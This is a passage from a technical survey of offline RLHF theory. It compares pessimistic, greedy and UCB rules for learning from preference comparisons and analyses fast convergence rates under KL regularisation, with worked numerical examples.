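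The reward of a₂ is 1 lower than that of a₃, so a₂ wins this comparison with probability 0.27. When it does, the MLE of the first weight is positive, and the greedy policy picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1. Further comparisons of a₁ with a₂ can't correct the mistake, so the expected loss approaches 0.27 as n grows. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1. They state this for every n above 1, but their proof assumes n above 500. Working through the likelihood gives the same failure in smaller samples.

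Pessimistic MLE does better if its reference vector is (0, 0, 0), the features of a₃. At 95% confidence, a single comparison can't rule out any value of the first weight that the cap on the weights allows, roughly −1.5 to 1.4, so the lower bounds for a₁ and a₂ are close to −1.5. The lower bound for a₃ is exactly 0, and the one for a₄ is about 0.1 minus a penalty that shrinks like 1/√n. With a penalty of two standard errors, the algorithm typically picks a₃ and loses 0.1 until it has about 1,600 comparisons, then switches to a₄. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√n.

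This success depends on the reference vector. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, which here is that of a₂. With that choice, the penalty for a₁ is small, but a₃ and a₄ differ from a₂ in the first feature, so their lower bounds are below −1. The algorithm then picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1 for every n, even when a₃ wins the single comparison. This doesn't contradict the general guarantee for pessimistic MLE, whose coverage term now grows like √n and cancels the benefit of more data.

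### What no method can avoid

Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every method. Let Λ be the largest value allowed for the coverage term of the best policy, with a reference vector of zero. For any method there is then a problem on which it loses at least a constant times

Λ · sqrt(d/n)

The proof uses d/3 equally common prompts with three answers each. In every prompt, a₃ has a reward of 0, and the data contain many comparisons of a₃ with a₂. The answer a₁ is either better or worse than a₂ by Δ, independently in each prompt, and only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve a₁. The learner has to guess separately for each prompt whether a₁ is better or worse than a₂.

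Suppose that d = 30, Λ = 10 and n = 100,000. Each of the 10 prompts has 10,000 comparisons, but only 200 of them involve a₁, so the standard error of its estimated reward is about 0.14. If Δ is also 0.14, even the best guess is wrong about 16% of the time. Each mistake costs 0.14, for an average loss of 0.02. The standard error is proportional to Λ·sqrt(d/n), and so is the Δ that makes the guess hard. (To keep the norm of the weights below 1, the proof requires Δ to be below 1/(6d), which takes more than 12d³Λ² comparisons. The example needs a cap of about 2 instead.)

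The lower bound matches the guarantee for pessimistic MLE in d, n and Λ, so no method has a better worst case on this class of problems, apart from factors that depend on the range of rewards. But this is no reason to prefer pessimism to greed. In the example, the greedy policy makes the best possible guess. A learner that subtracted two standard errors from the estimate for a₁ would fail to choose a₁ in 84% of the prompts where a₁ is better, and lose 0.12 on average in those prompts. Only the four-answer problem counts against the greedy policy. These results are for expected reward without a KL penalty, and subtracting one from the objective changes the best possible rate.

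### Worst cases when the counts are fixed

Zhu and colleagues' lower bound covers only problems in which the data cover the best policy. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, drop this condition. They study a single context with k actions and numerical labels. The number of labels for each action, nᵢ, is fixed, and the true means can be anything between 0 and 1. The learner picks the action with the highest value of

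r̂ᵢ + α/√nᵢ

A negative α gives LCB, α = 0 gives the greedy rule, and a positive α gives the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which favours actions with few labels. UCB is standard in online learning, where trying an uncertain action provides information. It seems counterproductive offline, because the learner cannot use that information.

Xiao and colleagues nevertheless prove the same worst-case guarantee for all three. Let β = sqrt(2·log(k/δ)), and let n_min be the smallest of the counts. For any α between −β and β, and a suitable δ, the expected loss is at most

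12 · sqrt( log(k/δ) / n_min )

With high probability, each estimate is within β/√nᵢ of the true mean, and the adjustment moves it by at most another β/√nᵢ. Every adjusted estimate is therefore within 2β/√n_min of the true mean, so picking the action with the highest one loses at most 4β/√n_min. Every method has a worst-case loss of at least order 1/√n_min, because the action with the fewest labels might be slightly better or slightly worse than the rest. All three rules are thus minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors, meaning that no method has a much smaller worst-case loss.

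This is a weak form of optimality when some action has hardly any labels. In the earlier example, one action has 1,000 labels and fifty others have one each. With n_min equal to 1, the guarantee exceeds the whole range of rewards, and the three rules tie because none of them can guarantee anything.

### Which rule suits which data

To separate the rules, Xiao and colleagues prove a bound for each that depends on the problem. Number the actions from best to worst, let Δᵢ be the reward lost by choosing action i, and let wᵢ = sqrt(8·log(k/δ)/nᵢ). Apart from an added δ, the bounds are

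LCB: smallest value over i of Δᵢ + wᵢ
UCB: smallest value over i of Δᵢ + (largest wⱼ among actions worse than i)
greedy: smallest value over i of Δᵢ + ½wᵢ + ½(largest wⱼ among actions worse than i)

LCB needs one good action with many labels. UCB needs many labels for every action worse than some good one, so that it can rule those actions out. The greedy rule needs both conditions. The next table applies the bounds to three actions with means of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, with δ = 0.01. Well-labelled actions have 10,000 labels and the others have 10. A dash means the bound is at least 0.7, the most any rule could lose.

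| Well-labelled actions | LCB | UCB | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.08 | – | – |
| Middle | 0.18 | – | – |
| Worst | – | 0.18 | – |
| Best and middle | 0.08 | – | – |
| Best and worst | 0.08 | 0.18 | – |
| Middle and worst | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

LCB has the better bound in four of the six rows. UCB is ahead only when the well-labelled actions are exactly the worst ones. Xiao and colleagues use this pattern to argue for LCB. Suppose that m of the k actions have unlimited labels, that the rest have one each, and that every choice of the m is equally likely. LCB then has a smaller bound on its loss than UCB with probability at least 1 − m!(k − m)!/k!. This is a half with two actions and at least 0.99 with 100. If 50 of the 100 are well labelled, UCB is ahead for only one of about 10²⁹ possible choices of those 50. The same argument favours LCB over the greedy rule.

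The comparison's weak point is its assumption that every pattern is equally likely. If the labelled answers come from a fairly good model, the data should favour LCB even more. But a developer who mainly collects labels for a model's failures could get data like the third row. The comparison is also only between upper bounds, and a rule with a poor bound can still perform well.

Xiao and colleagues therefore measured the actual losses in simulations with 100 actions, whose mean rewards fell from 1 in steps of 0.01. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, and they ran each rule 500 times per setting. LCB had the smallest loss when the best action, or the tenth best, received 30% of the labels and the others shared the rest equally. UCB had the smallest loss when the best action, or the ten best, received hardly any labels. With two actions, LCB and UCB each had the smallest loss on half of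 the problems. As the researchers added actions and chose at random which ones were well labelled, the share of problems on which LCB beat both other rules quickly approached 1.

### How the two results fit together

Changing the first weight in the four-answer problem from −1 to +1 shows why the two analyses lead to different conclusions. The best answer is then a₁, with a reward of 1.1, and a₂ beats a₃ with probability 0.73. The table gives the expected loss when n is large.

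| First weight | Greedy | Pessimistic, with a₃ as the reference | Pessimistic, with a₂ as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 | 0.27 | 1 | 0 |

The data barely distinguish the two rows, since the distinction depends on a single comparison. With a₃ as the reference, Zhu and colleagues' guarantee is useful only in the upper row, where the data cover the difference between the best answer and the reference. Their class of problems excludes the lower row. A worst-case analysis like Xiao and colleagues' includes both rows, and the greedy policy then has the lowest maximum loss, 0.27 against 1.

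Pessimism is therefore useful when the analyst has reason to believe that the data cover a good policy. Without such a reason, an action with few labels could just as well be the best one, so avoiding it is also risky.

Xiao and colleagues build this preference into a criterion that favours LCB. They divide a rule's loss by the error a good estimator would make in estimating the best action's reward, given which action is best. This error is large when the best action has few labels, so losses on such problems count for little. For LCB, the ratio is at most a constant times sqrt(log n) on every problem, but for the greedy rule and UCB, there are sequences of label counts on which it exceeds sqrt(log n) by a factor that grows without limit.

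In the example with 51 actions, the best action has 1,000 labels and a standard error of about 0.014. The greedy rule's loss of 0.3 is about 20 times that standard error. If one of the fifty actions with a single label had a mean of 0.9, LCB would miss it and lose 0.2, but the standard error for that action is 0.3, so this loss counts as unavoidable under the criterion. Xiao and colleagues present the result as a characterisation of pessimism, and it seems to be no more than that. Someone who worries about missing good but rarely tried actions would choose different weights.

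### When the most frequent action is the better choice

LCB can also seem too conservative if we assume that the data cover the best action. With a single context, a C* below 2 means that the behaviour policy takes the best action more than half the time. The learner can then ignore the rewards and pick the most frequent action. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that this rule's expected loss falls exponentially with n. For C* = 1.5, the loss is at most exp(−0.059n), which is 0.003 with 100 labels and about 2 in 10 trillion with 500.

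LCB can't match this rate. Suppose every label is 0 or 1, the better of two actions has a mean of 0.50 and 67 labels, and the other has a mean of 0.45 and 33 labels. With δ = 0.05, LCB picks the worse action about 12% of the time. A larger penalty would help, because LCB approaches the most-frequent-action rule as the penalty grows, and the better action has more labels here.

A learner that doesn't know C* can't tune LCB's penalty to be optimal at both C* = 1.5 and C* = 6. To get an exponential rate at C* = 1.5, the logarithmic term in the penalty would have to grow like a power of n. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that with C* = 6 such a penalty makes LCB lose more than the usual 1/√n on some problem. The most-frequent-action rule fails completely once C* exceeds 2. LCB's shortfall may matter little in practice, since with the usual penalty the proven minimum loss at C* = 1.5 is only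 a high power of 1/n.

The exception disappears with two or more contexts because, even when C* is below 2, the most frequent action can be wrong in some contexts. So no method can have an exponential worst-case rate, and LCB is again optimal up to logarithmic factors.

### Why no rule is best on every problem

A more ambitious goal than minimax optimality is to do about as well on each problem as the method best suited to it. Some online bandit algorithms achieve this as the number of trials goes to infinity. Xiao and colleagues prove that no offline method can, even with two actions and normally distributed noise.

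The comparison includes only methods whose worst-case loss is within a constant factor of the minimum, to exclude a rule that always picks action 1. The benchmark for each problem is the smallest loss that any of these methods achieves on it. The proof pairs a problem in which action 1 is better with its mirror image.

Suppose actions 1 and 2 have means 1 and 0, with 20 labels for each action. The greedy rule picks the wrong action with probability 0.08%. A second rule, which picks action 2 only if its estimate is at least 0.22 higher, makes this mistake 14 times less often. If the means are swapped, the second rule errs nine times as often as the greedy one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on testing one hypothesis against another, the greedy rule is the best compromise between the two problems, so no rule can match the benchmark on both. With 80 labels for each action, the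 noise halves, and if the second rule's threshold is also halved, to 0.11, the factor of 14 becomes about 120. In general, the gap grows exponentially with √n_min.

Xiao and colleagues describe this as arbitrarily larger regret (expected loss). The ratio between the two methods' regrets can be arbitrarily large, but with 80 labels the greedy rule's regret is about 1 in 8 billion. The theorem shows that no method can be within a constant factor of the best on every problem, but it doesn't show that a sensible method must lose much reward on these problems.

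### Losses that shrink exponentially

The bounds of order 1/√n also overstate the loss on most individual problems. Chen and Tan, in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that the loss can shrink exponentially in n on any fixed problem with a linear reward, finitely many prompts and answers, and a unique best answer to each prompt. They also assume that the share of comparisons for each pair stays fixed as n grows.

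Their algorithm, RL-LOW (Reinforcement Learning with Locally Optimal Weights), first calculates how often each answer wins in each labelled pair. It limits these win rates to the range that the bound on rewards allows, then converts them to reward differences with the Bradley–Terry formula. To compare any two answers, it writes their feature difference as a weighted sum of the differences within labelled pairs. Many choices of weights may be possible, and RL-LOW uses those that minimise

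γ = sum over labelled pairs of (weight)² / (share of the comparisons)

This roughly minimises the variance of the estimated reward difference. If every answer has its own feature, γ/n is the electrical resistance between the two answers, as in the earlier analysis of coverage by pairs. The algorithm then greedily picks the answer with the highest estimated reward, without subtracting a penalty.

The hardness of a problem, H, is the largest value of γ/Δ² over all prompts and all answers other than the best, where Δ is the reward lost by choosing that answer. Halving the smallest Δ can quadruple H. Chen and Tan prove that, once n exceeds a threshold that depends on the problem, the expected loss is at most exp(−n/(C·H)), where C depends on the range of rewards.

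This is compatible with a worst case of order 1/√n. The next table uses a normal approximation for one prompt with two answers and n direct comparisons.

| Comparisons | Expected loss if the gap is 0.3 | Largest expected loss over all gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| 400 | 0.0004 | 0.017 |
| 1,600 | 5 in 10 billion | 0.0085 |

The problem in the middle column is fixed, so it becomes easy with enough data. In the last column, the problem gets harder as n grows, because the most damaging gap is always about three quarters of a standard error. Chen and Tan prove that RL-LOW also has a worst-case loss of order 1/√n for given features and shares of comparisons. Converting the guarantee for pessimistic MLE to an expected loss gives √(log(n)/n), which is slightly worse. They didn't try to prove an exponential rate for pessimistic MLE, because its failure probability δ would have to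 shrink like exp(−n/H), and the learner doesn't know H.

They also consider protecting labellers' privacy by adding noise to the win rates rather than flipping individual labels. The added noise in a win rate shrinks like 1/n, while the sampling error shrinks only like 1/√n, so with enough data the privacy protection no longer affects the exponential rate. Randomised response reduces the effective number of labels by the same factor however large the dataset is, but adding noise to the win rates requires somebody to hold the true labels.

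Chen and Tan call RL-LOW optimal for individual problems, but by a looser standard than Xiao and colleagues', so the two results don't conflict. For many problems, Chen and Tan construct a second one that is at most eight times as hard, and prove that any method's losses on the two add up to at least exp(−n/(C′·H)), with a different constant C′. RL-LOW therefore has the right exponent only up to a constant factor. In the example with means of 1 and 0, the greedy rule's loss was 120 times the leaning rule's at 80 labels per action, while the logarithms of the two losses were −22.8 and −27.6. The ratio of the logarithms approaches 1 as n grows, so a gap that keeps every method from meeting Xiao and colleagues' standard makes no difference under Chen and Tan's. A constant factor in the exponent can still matter in practice, since it multiplies the number of labels needed.

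The exponential rate also requires much broader coverage than pessimism does. The feature difference between any two answers to a prompt, even bad ones, must be a combination of the feature differences within labelled pairs. Chen and Tan show that without this condition no method can make the loss vanish on every problem. Zhu and colleagues' four-answer problem meets the condition, but the share of comparisons between a₂ and a₃ is 1/n rather than fixed. The hardness H then equals n once n exceeds 100, so n/H stays at 1 and the bound doesn't improve as n grows. RL-LOW relies on the same single comparison as the greedy MLE and picks one of the two bad answers in the same 27% of cases.

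## Proofs for policies kept near a reference policy

The guarantees so far are for expected reward alone, without the KL penalty that language model developers usually subtract. If the objective includes this penalty, the worst-case loss can shrink like 1/n instead of 1/√n once the dataset size n is large enough.

### The regularised objective and its solution

The regularised value of a policy is the objective from the introduction, with the true reward in place of the estimate. For a single prompt, it is

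J(π) = average of r(a) under π − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) under π. With many prompts, J is averaged over ρ. The proofs below mostly assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the reference policy produced the labelled answers.

To derive the solution given in the introduction, define

π_η(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(η r(a)) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(a)·exp(η r(a)) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = (1/η)·[log(π_η(a)/π_ref(a)) + log Z]. Substituting this into J, the terms with π_ref cancel and

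J(π) = (1/η) · log Z − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_η)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π_η. So π_η is the unique best policy, and any other policy π̂ falls short of it by

J(π_η) − J(π̂) = KL(π̂ ‖ π_η) / η

This shortfall is the regularised gap. It takes the place of suboptimality in the proofs below.

### Why the error enters squared

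The learner uses an estimate r̂ in place of r and obtains a policy π̂. Let Δ(a) = r̂(a) − r(a) be the error. Then π̂ is proportional to π_η(a)·exp(ηΔ(a)), and

KL(π̂ ‖ π_η) = η · (average of Δ under π̂) − log(average of exp(ηΔ) under π_η)

Let m and v be the mean and variance of Δ under π_η. When ηΔ is small, the first term is about ηm + η²v and the second about ηm + η²v/2. The difference is η²v/2, and dividing by η gives

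regularised gap ≈ (η/2) · variance of the reward error

The mean of the error no longer appears, so an estimate that is too high by the same amount for every answer to a prompt does no harm. This suits comparison labels, which contain no information about the level of the reward.

Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, the first is better by 0.5, and η = 2. The best regularised policy gives the better answer 73% of the time. If the learner overestimates the difference by 0.1, its policy gives that answer 77% of the time and the gap is 0.0018. If it overestimates the difference by 0.2, its policy gives that answer 80% of the time and the gap is 0.0069, so doubling the error almost quadruples the gap.

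The squared error of an average of n labels shrinks like 1/n, and so does the regularised policy's gap. Errors shift this policy gradually, and near its best point a small shift lowers the objective very little. A greedy policy's gap may not shrink as fast, because the policy stays the same until an error changes the ranking of two answers, and then it loses the whole difference between them, which can be almost as large as the unsquared error.

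### What the first proofs missed

Researchers analysed this objective before they noticed the fast rate. Xiong and colleagues (2023) studied it with a pessimistic method, but their bound still required on the order of 1/ε² labels for a regularised gap of ε. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) traces the slow rate in such work to techniques carried over from ordinary bandits.

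Those techniques start from the three-bracket identity used for ratings, with J in place of expected reward. The middle bracket is never positive, so the analyst drops it and bounds the other two by the size of the reward error. In the example, suppose that the error of 0.1 consists of an overestimate of 0.05 for one answer and an underestimate of 0.05 for the other. The three brackets are then

−0.0231 − 0.0019 + 0.0269 = 0.0018

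(the figures are rounded). Dropping the middle bracket only doubles the result, to 0.0037. Bounding the first and last brackets separately loosens it far more. Each could be as large as 0.05, so the bound is 0.1. The two brackets nearly cancel, though, because π̂ and π_η are almost the same policy and an error in the reward affects their values almost equally.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues kept the cancellation and obtained the first bound of order η/ε for this problem. Their lemma gives the gap as η times the variance of Δ under an intermediate policy, which is the best regularised policy for a reward somewhere between r and r̂. (As an equality, this should have η/2, as the calculation above shows, but the upper bound they draw from it is correct.)

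Their algorithm isn't purely offline. It collects labels for answers from the reference policy, fits a first policy, and then collects more labels for answers from that policy. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, convert the result to fixed data, where it needs about ηD²·log N/ε labels. Here N measures the size of the class of reward functions, and D² measures coverage. For one answer, D² is the largest possible value of

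(squared disagreement between two reward functions on this answer) / (their mean squared disagreement over the data)

and the bound uses the worst answer of all. With linear rewards, the ratio is at most φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, where Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the data. If each answer to a single prompt has its own reward, the ratio is 1/π_ref(a), so one answer that the reference policy gives 1% of the time raises D² to 100, however bad that answer is. This is all-policy coverage.

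### Why overestimates are more expensive

The condition has to be this strong because the intermediate policy depends on the error. Suppose answers A and B each have a true reward of 0.5, the reference policy gives B 1% of the time, and η = 10. Since the answers are equally good, the best regularised policy is the reference policy.

| Estimated reward of B | Learned policy gives B | Regularised gap |
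|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0 |
| 0 | 0.007% | 0.001 |

The two errors have the same size, but the overestimate causes a loss about 200 times as large. The second-order formula gives 0.012 in both cases and is badly wrong, because ηΔ is 5 rather than close to zero. The overestimate moves probability onto the answer with the error, so the variance of the error grows from π_η to π̂, whereas the underestimate moves probability away from that answer.

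Zhao, Ji and colleagues turn this asymmetry into a proof. Suppose r̂ is a valid lower bound, so that Δ is never positive, and let π_γ be the best regularised policy for the reward r + γΔ. Increasing γ from 0 to 1 moves probability away from the answers with the largest errors. Formally, the average of Δ² under π_γ changes at the rate

η · [average of Δ³ − (average of Δ²)·(average of Δ)]

which is η times the covariance of Δ and Δ². For a variable that is never positive, a higher value means a smaller square, so this covariance can't be positive. The average squared error is therefore largest at γ = 0, where the policy is π_η, and

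regularised gap ≤ η · average of (r − r̂)² under π_η

The intermediate policy no longer appears, and the data only need to cover π_η. In the bound of order η/ε, an average of D² under π_η replaces the worst-case D². In the example with two equally good answers, this average is 2, while the worst case is 100.

Here, pessimism controls which policy weights the errors, and the penalty appears squared in the bound. In the proofs for plain reward, pessimism instead kept the last of the three brackets from being positive, and the bound contained the penalty itself.

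Avoiding a rare answer can still do harm when that answer is good. If B were really worth 1 and the learner avoided it completely for lack of labels, the regularised gap would be 0.09. The best regularised policy would give B 60% of the time, 60 times as often as the reference policy does, so the data would cover the best policy poorly.

### KL-PCB with a finite set of answers

Zhao, Ji and colleagues call their algorithm KL-PCB, for KL-regularised pessimistic contextual bandits. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, analyse a version for S contexts and A actions, with a separate reward for each pair. As in LCB, the learner subtracts a penalty from each pair's average rating, in this case

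b(x, a) = sqrt( 4·log(2SA/δ) / N(x, a) )

N(x, a) is again the number of labels for the pair (x, a), and a pair with no labels gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1. The learner then uses these lower bounds as r̂ in the policy formula.

Let C be the largest ratio of π_η(a | x) to π_ref(a | x). It resembles C*, but the comparator is now the best regularised policy, so C depends on η. If the penalties are valid, each lower bound is within 2b of the true reward, and the gap is at most 4η times the average of b² under π_η. A pair receives about nρ(x)π_ref(a | x) labels, so its b² is roughly 1/(nρ(x)π_ref(a | x)), apart from constants and logarithms. Weighting by ρ(x)π_η(a | x) leaves

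π_η(a | x) / (n·π_ref(a | x)) ≤ C/n

for each pair. There are SA pairs, so the bound is of order ηSAC/n.

The usual argument for lower confidence bounds gives a second bound, of order √(SAC/n), which doesn't contain η. KL-PCB satisfies both bounds, and they both equal 1/η when η = √(n/(SAC)). The fast rate therefore applies only to gaps smaller than 1/η.

With one prompt, ten answers and C = 5, SAC is 50. The table omits constants and logarithms, and holds C fixed even though C would normally change with η.

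| η | Fast bound, n = 5,000 | Slow bound, n = 5,000 | Fast bound, n = 500,000 | Slow bound, n = 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

With 5,000 labels, the two regimes meet at η = 10, where both bounds are 0.1. With 500,000 labels, they meet at η = 100. For any fixed η, enough data leads to the fast regime.

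These figures show how the bounds scale, not how many labels are needed. The proof of the fast bound includes a factor of 128 and a squared logarithm, so with δ = 0.05 and η = 10 it guarantees a gap of 0.1 only after about 23 million labels, not 5,000.

### Lower bounds in both regimes

Ji, Di and colleagues also prove lower bounds that match both upper bounds up to logarithmic factors. No method can therefore do much better, and the amount of data required is essentially known for finite sets of answers with numerical labels. Earlier lower bounds from Zhao, Ji and colleagues had the right dependence on n, η and C, but they used problems with only two answers, so they missed the factor A. The earlier upper bound was also too high by a factor of SA in this setting, because its penalty had to allow for every function in a reward class at once.

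The number of answers, A, matters more here than in the proofs for plain reward, where it appeared only inside a logarithm. When regularisation towards the reference policy is strong, the best regularised policy gives every answer some probability, so the learner needs a good estimate for each. The hard problem in this regime has about A/2 answers whose rewards are either above or below 1/2 by √(A/n), which is too small to detect reliably from the data. The learner gets a constant fraction of them wrong, and each mistake adds about η/n to its shortfall, for a total of about ηA/n.

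When the pull is weak, A appears for another reason. Suppose a uniform reference policy chooses among nine answers, three equally good and six slightly worse. A policy that always gives one of the good answers has a coverage ratio of 9. The best regularised policy spreads its probability equally over all three, however large η is, so its ratio is only 3. The problem is about as hard as before, and the factor A compensates for the smaller C. Ji, Di and colleagues show that the worst proportion is two bad answers for every good one. A higher proportion of good answers makes the learner less likely to make a mistake, while a lower proportion makes C larger.

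The lower bounds also have large constants. With S = 1, A = 10, C = 5 and n = 5,000, the bound for weak regularisation formally applies only when η is above about 890, whereas the threshold would be 10 without the constants. For values of η between the two regimes, Ji, Di and colleagues argue that a method with n labels can't do better than one that receives more labels and may discard some, so the lower bound of order 1/η from the edge of the fast regime still holds.

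Zhao, Ji and colleagues tested the rate in simulations, averaging 100 trials for each point. On two-answer problems taken from their lower bound, the gap fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. They also used MNIST, with one reference policy that guessed uniformly and another that chose the digit 0 about half the time. The choice of reference policy mattered considerably in small samples, but its effect vanished as the samples grew. These experiments confirm the predicted effects of n and coverage, but they don't show how much KL-PCB gains from its penalty.

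### Leaving out the pessimism

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that a learner can reach the fast rate with no form of caution beyond the KL penalty, which already keeps the policy near the data. They use "greedy sampling" to mean fitting the reward by maximum likelihood and inserting it directly into the formula for π_η. The resulting policy is greedy in that it ignores uncertainty about the reward, but it is still random and still pulled towards the reference policy.

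Their argument uses a limit on how far any candidate policy can move. The probability ratio of a candidate with reward function f is

π_f(a) / π_ref(a) = exp(η f(a)) / Z

If f lies between 0 and 1, the numerator and Z both lie between 1 and exp(η), so the ratio lies between exp(−η) and exp(η). This holds for the best policy, the learned policy and every intermediate policy, and it also implies that C is at most exp(η). The variance of the error under the intermediate policy is therefore at most exp(η) times its variance under the reference policy, which gives

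regularised gap ≤ (η/2) · exp(η) · variance of the error under π_ref

The data then only need to cover the reference policy, which they do automatically if that policy produced them. Wu, Yang and colleagues call this single-policy coverage. A 2026 paper on forward KL, discussed below, groups it with the all-policy results, which seems more informative because data that cover the reference policy also cover every candidate, up to a factor of exp(η).

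The factor exp(η) is 2.7 for η = 1, so the method loses little by ignoring uncertainty. For η = 10 it is about 22,000, which replaces C = 5 in the earlier example and multiplies the number of labels by about 4,400. The theorem for Bradley–Terry comparisons is looser, with a factor of exp(2η + 1), because its proof changes the distribution of both answers in a pair. The argument above suggests that one factor of exp(η) is enough, and Ji, Di and colleagues list the result in that form. The factor depends on η multiplied by the range of rewards, so doubling all rewards without changing η squares it.

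Wu, Yang and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. A small example suggests that it is necessary for greedy sampling. Let A and B be equally good, let η = 10, and suppose the reference policy gives B once in 22,000 answers. In 11,000 comparisons of answers drawn from this policy, there is an 18% chance that B appears exactly once and wins. The MLE then estimates that B is better than A by 1, the largest difference allowed. Multiplying B's tiny probability by exp(10) makes it about as likely as A, and the regularised gap is 0.43. Averaged over datasets, the gap is therefore at least 0.08. The same error occurs for any large η if B has probability exp(−η) and the learner has exp(η)/2 comparisons, so the number of labels needed to avoid it grows like exp(η).

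The exponential factor matters only until all the errors are well below 1/η. After that, the second-order formula applies and the factor drops out. Greedy sampling may then do slightly better than KL-PCB, because its estimates aren't deliberately too low. If some answers are rare, the errors take longer to get this small, since the learner must see those answers often enough to rule out a large overestimate.

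The experiments by Wu, Yang and colleagues don't test the case that needs the most data. They use six actions and η = 1 to compare greedy sampling with optimistic methods that collect new labels as they learn. Greedy sampling had a slightly higher cumulative loss but a similar rate of improvement. Its practical advantage is simplicity, since it doesn't require computing a confidence bound for a large language model.

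### Penalising the opposite divergence

KL divergence isn't symmetric. The penalty used so far, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is called reverse KL. Forward KL is KL(π_ref ‖ π), the average of log(π_ref(a)/π(a)) under the reference policy, and it mainly penalises a policy for abandoning answers that the reference policy gives. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, prove the first fast rates for it. The solution for one prompt is

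π(a) = π_ref(a) / (η·(λ − r(a)))

where λ is the number above all the rewards that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The next table compares the two penalties for a better answer with a reward of 1 and a worse one with a reward of 0.

| Reference policy gives the better answer | η | With reverse KL | With forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.3% | 91% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.7% | 10% |
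| 1% | 5 | 60% | 80% |

Forward KL never reduces an answer's probability by more than a factor of 1 + η, whereas reverse KL can reduce it by a factor of almost exp(η), so poor answers lose probability more slowly under forward KL as η grows. But forward KL also lets the probability of a rare answer with a high reward rise much further when η is small. In the third row, the ratio to the reference policy is 10, well above the limit of exp(1) for reverse KL. The argument for greedy sampling therefore doesn't apply to forward KL, and overestimating a rare answer's reward can do more harm.

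The pessimism proof doesn't carry over directly either. With reverse KL, lower bounds on reward guarantee that the squared error is largest under the best policy. For forward KL, the corresponding rate of change has no fixed sign. The forward-KL paper instead bounds twice the gap by the gap itself plus a term that depends on the squared errors, then subtracts the gap from both sides. The result is

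regularised gap ≤ 2η · sum over answers of (π*(a)²/π_ref(a)) · (r(a) − r̂(a))²

where π* is here the best policy for the forward-KL objective. The step requires r̂ never to exceed r, so pessimism is still essential. Inserting the number of labels for each answer gives a bound of order ηSAC²/n, with C² in place of C. With C = 5, that means five times as many labels. The matching lower bound is only ηSA/n, proved for data spread evenly over the answers, and nobody yet knows whether C² is necessary.

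Reverse KL also differs from forward KL in assigning an infinite penalty to answers that the reference policy never gives. Under forward KL, the optimal policy may use an answer that is missing from the data, and no amount of data can show whether it should. The proof avoids this by considering only answers that the reference policy can give. The shape of the penalty affects coverage in other ways too. For chi-squared and similar penalties, Zhao, Ji and colleagues had already proved in 2025 that a fast rate needs neither pessimism nor a coverage ratio.

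### What the fast rate means for plain reward

A small regularised gap doesn't guarantee a high reward, because π_η, the best regularised policy, gives up some reward to stay near the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives the best of ten answers 20% of the time, the other nine are each worse by 0.17, and η = 10. Even with a perfect estimate of the reward, π_η gives the best answer only 58% of the time, and its average reward is 0.07 lower than if it always gave the best answer. The regularised gap is already zero, so more labels can't reduce this loss.

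Increasing η can. The best regularised policy has at least as high a regularised value as the policy that always gives the best answer. That policy's penalty is log(1/0.2)/η, or 1.6/η, and therefore

loss in plain reward ≤ regularised gap + 1.6/η

To get the loss below ε from this bound, the learner can allow ε/2 for each term, which requires η to be about 3.2/ε. The fast rate applies only to gaps below 1/η, and the permitted gap of ε/2 is larger than that, so the slow bound is better. It requires SAC/(ε/2)² labels. The table again uses SAC = 50 and ignores constants and logarithms.

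| Target ε | Labels for a regularised gap of ε, with η = 10 | η for a plain-reward loss of ε | Labels for a plain-reward loss of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 32 | 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 50,000 | 320 | 2 million |
| 0.001 | 500,000 | 3,200 | 200 million |

Making the target ten times smaller requires ten times as many labels in the second column and a hundred times as many in the last. A better proof couldn't remove this difference, since the lower bounds for plain reward apply to every method, including those that use a KL penalty. Increasing η in this way is even worse for greedy sampling, because its guarantee would contain exp(3.2/ε), which is about 8 × 10¹³ when ε = 0.1.

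This is a worst case over problems where rewards may differ by as little as ε. On a fixed problem with a clearly best answer, the probability π_η gives to the other answers falls exponentially as η grows, so η needs to grow only like log(1/ε). For example, if the nine other answers are worse by 0.3, π_η loses 0.05 with η = 10 and 0.003 with η = 20.

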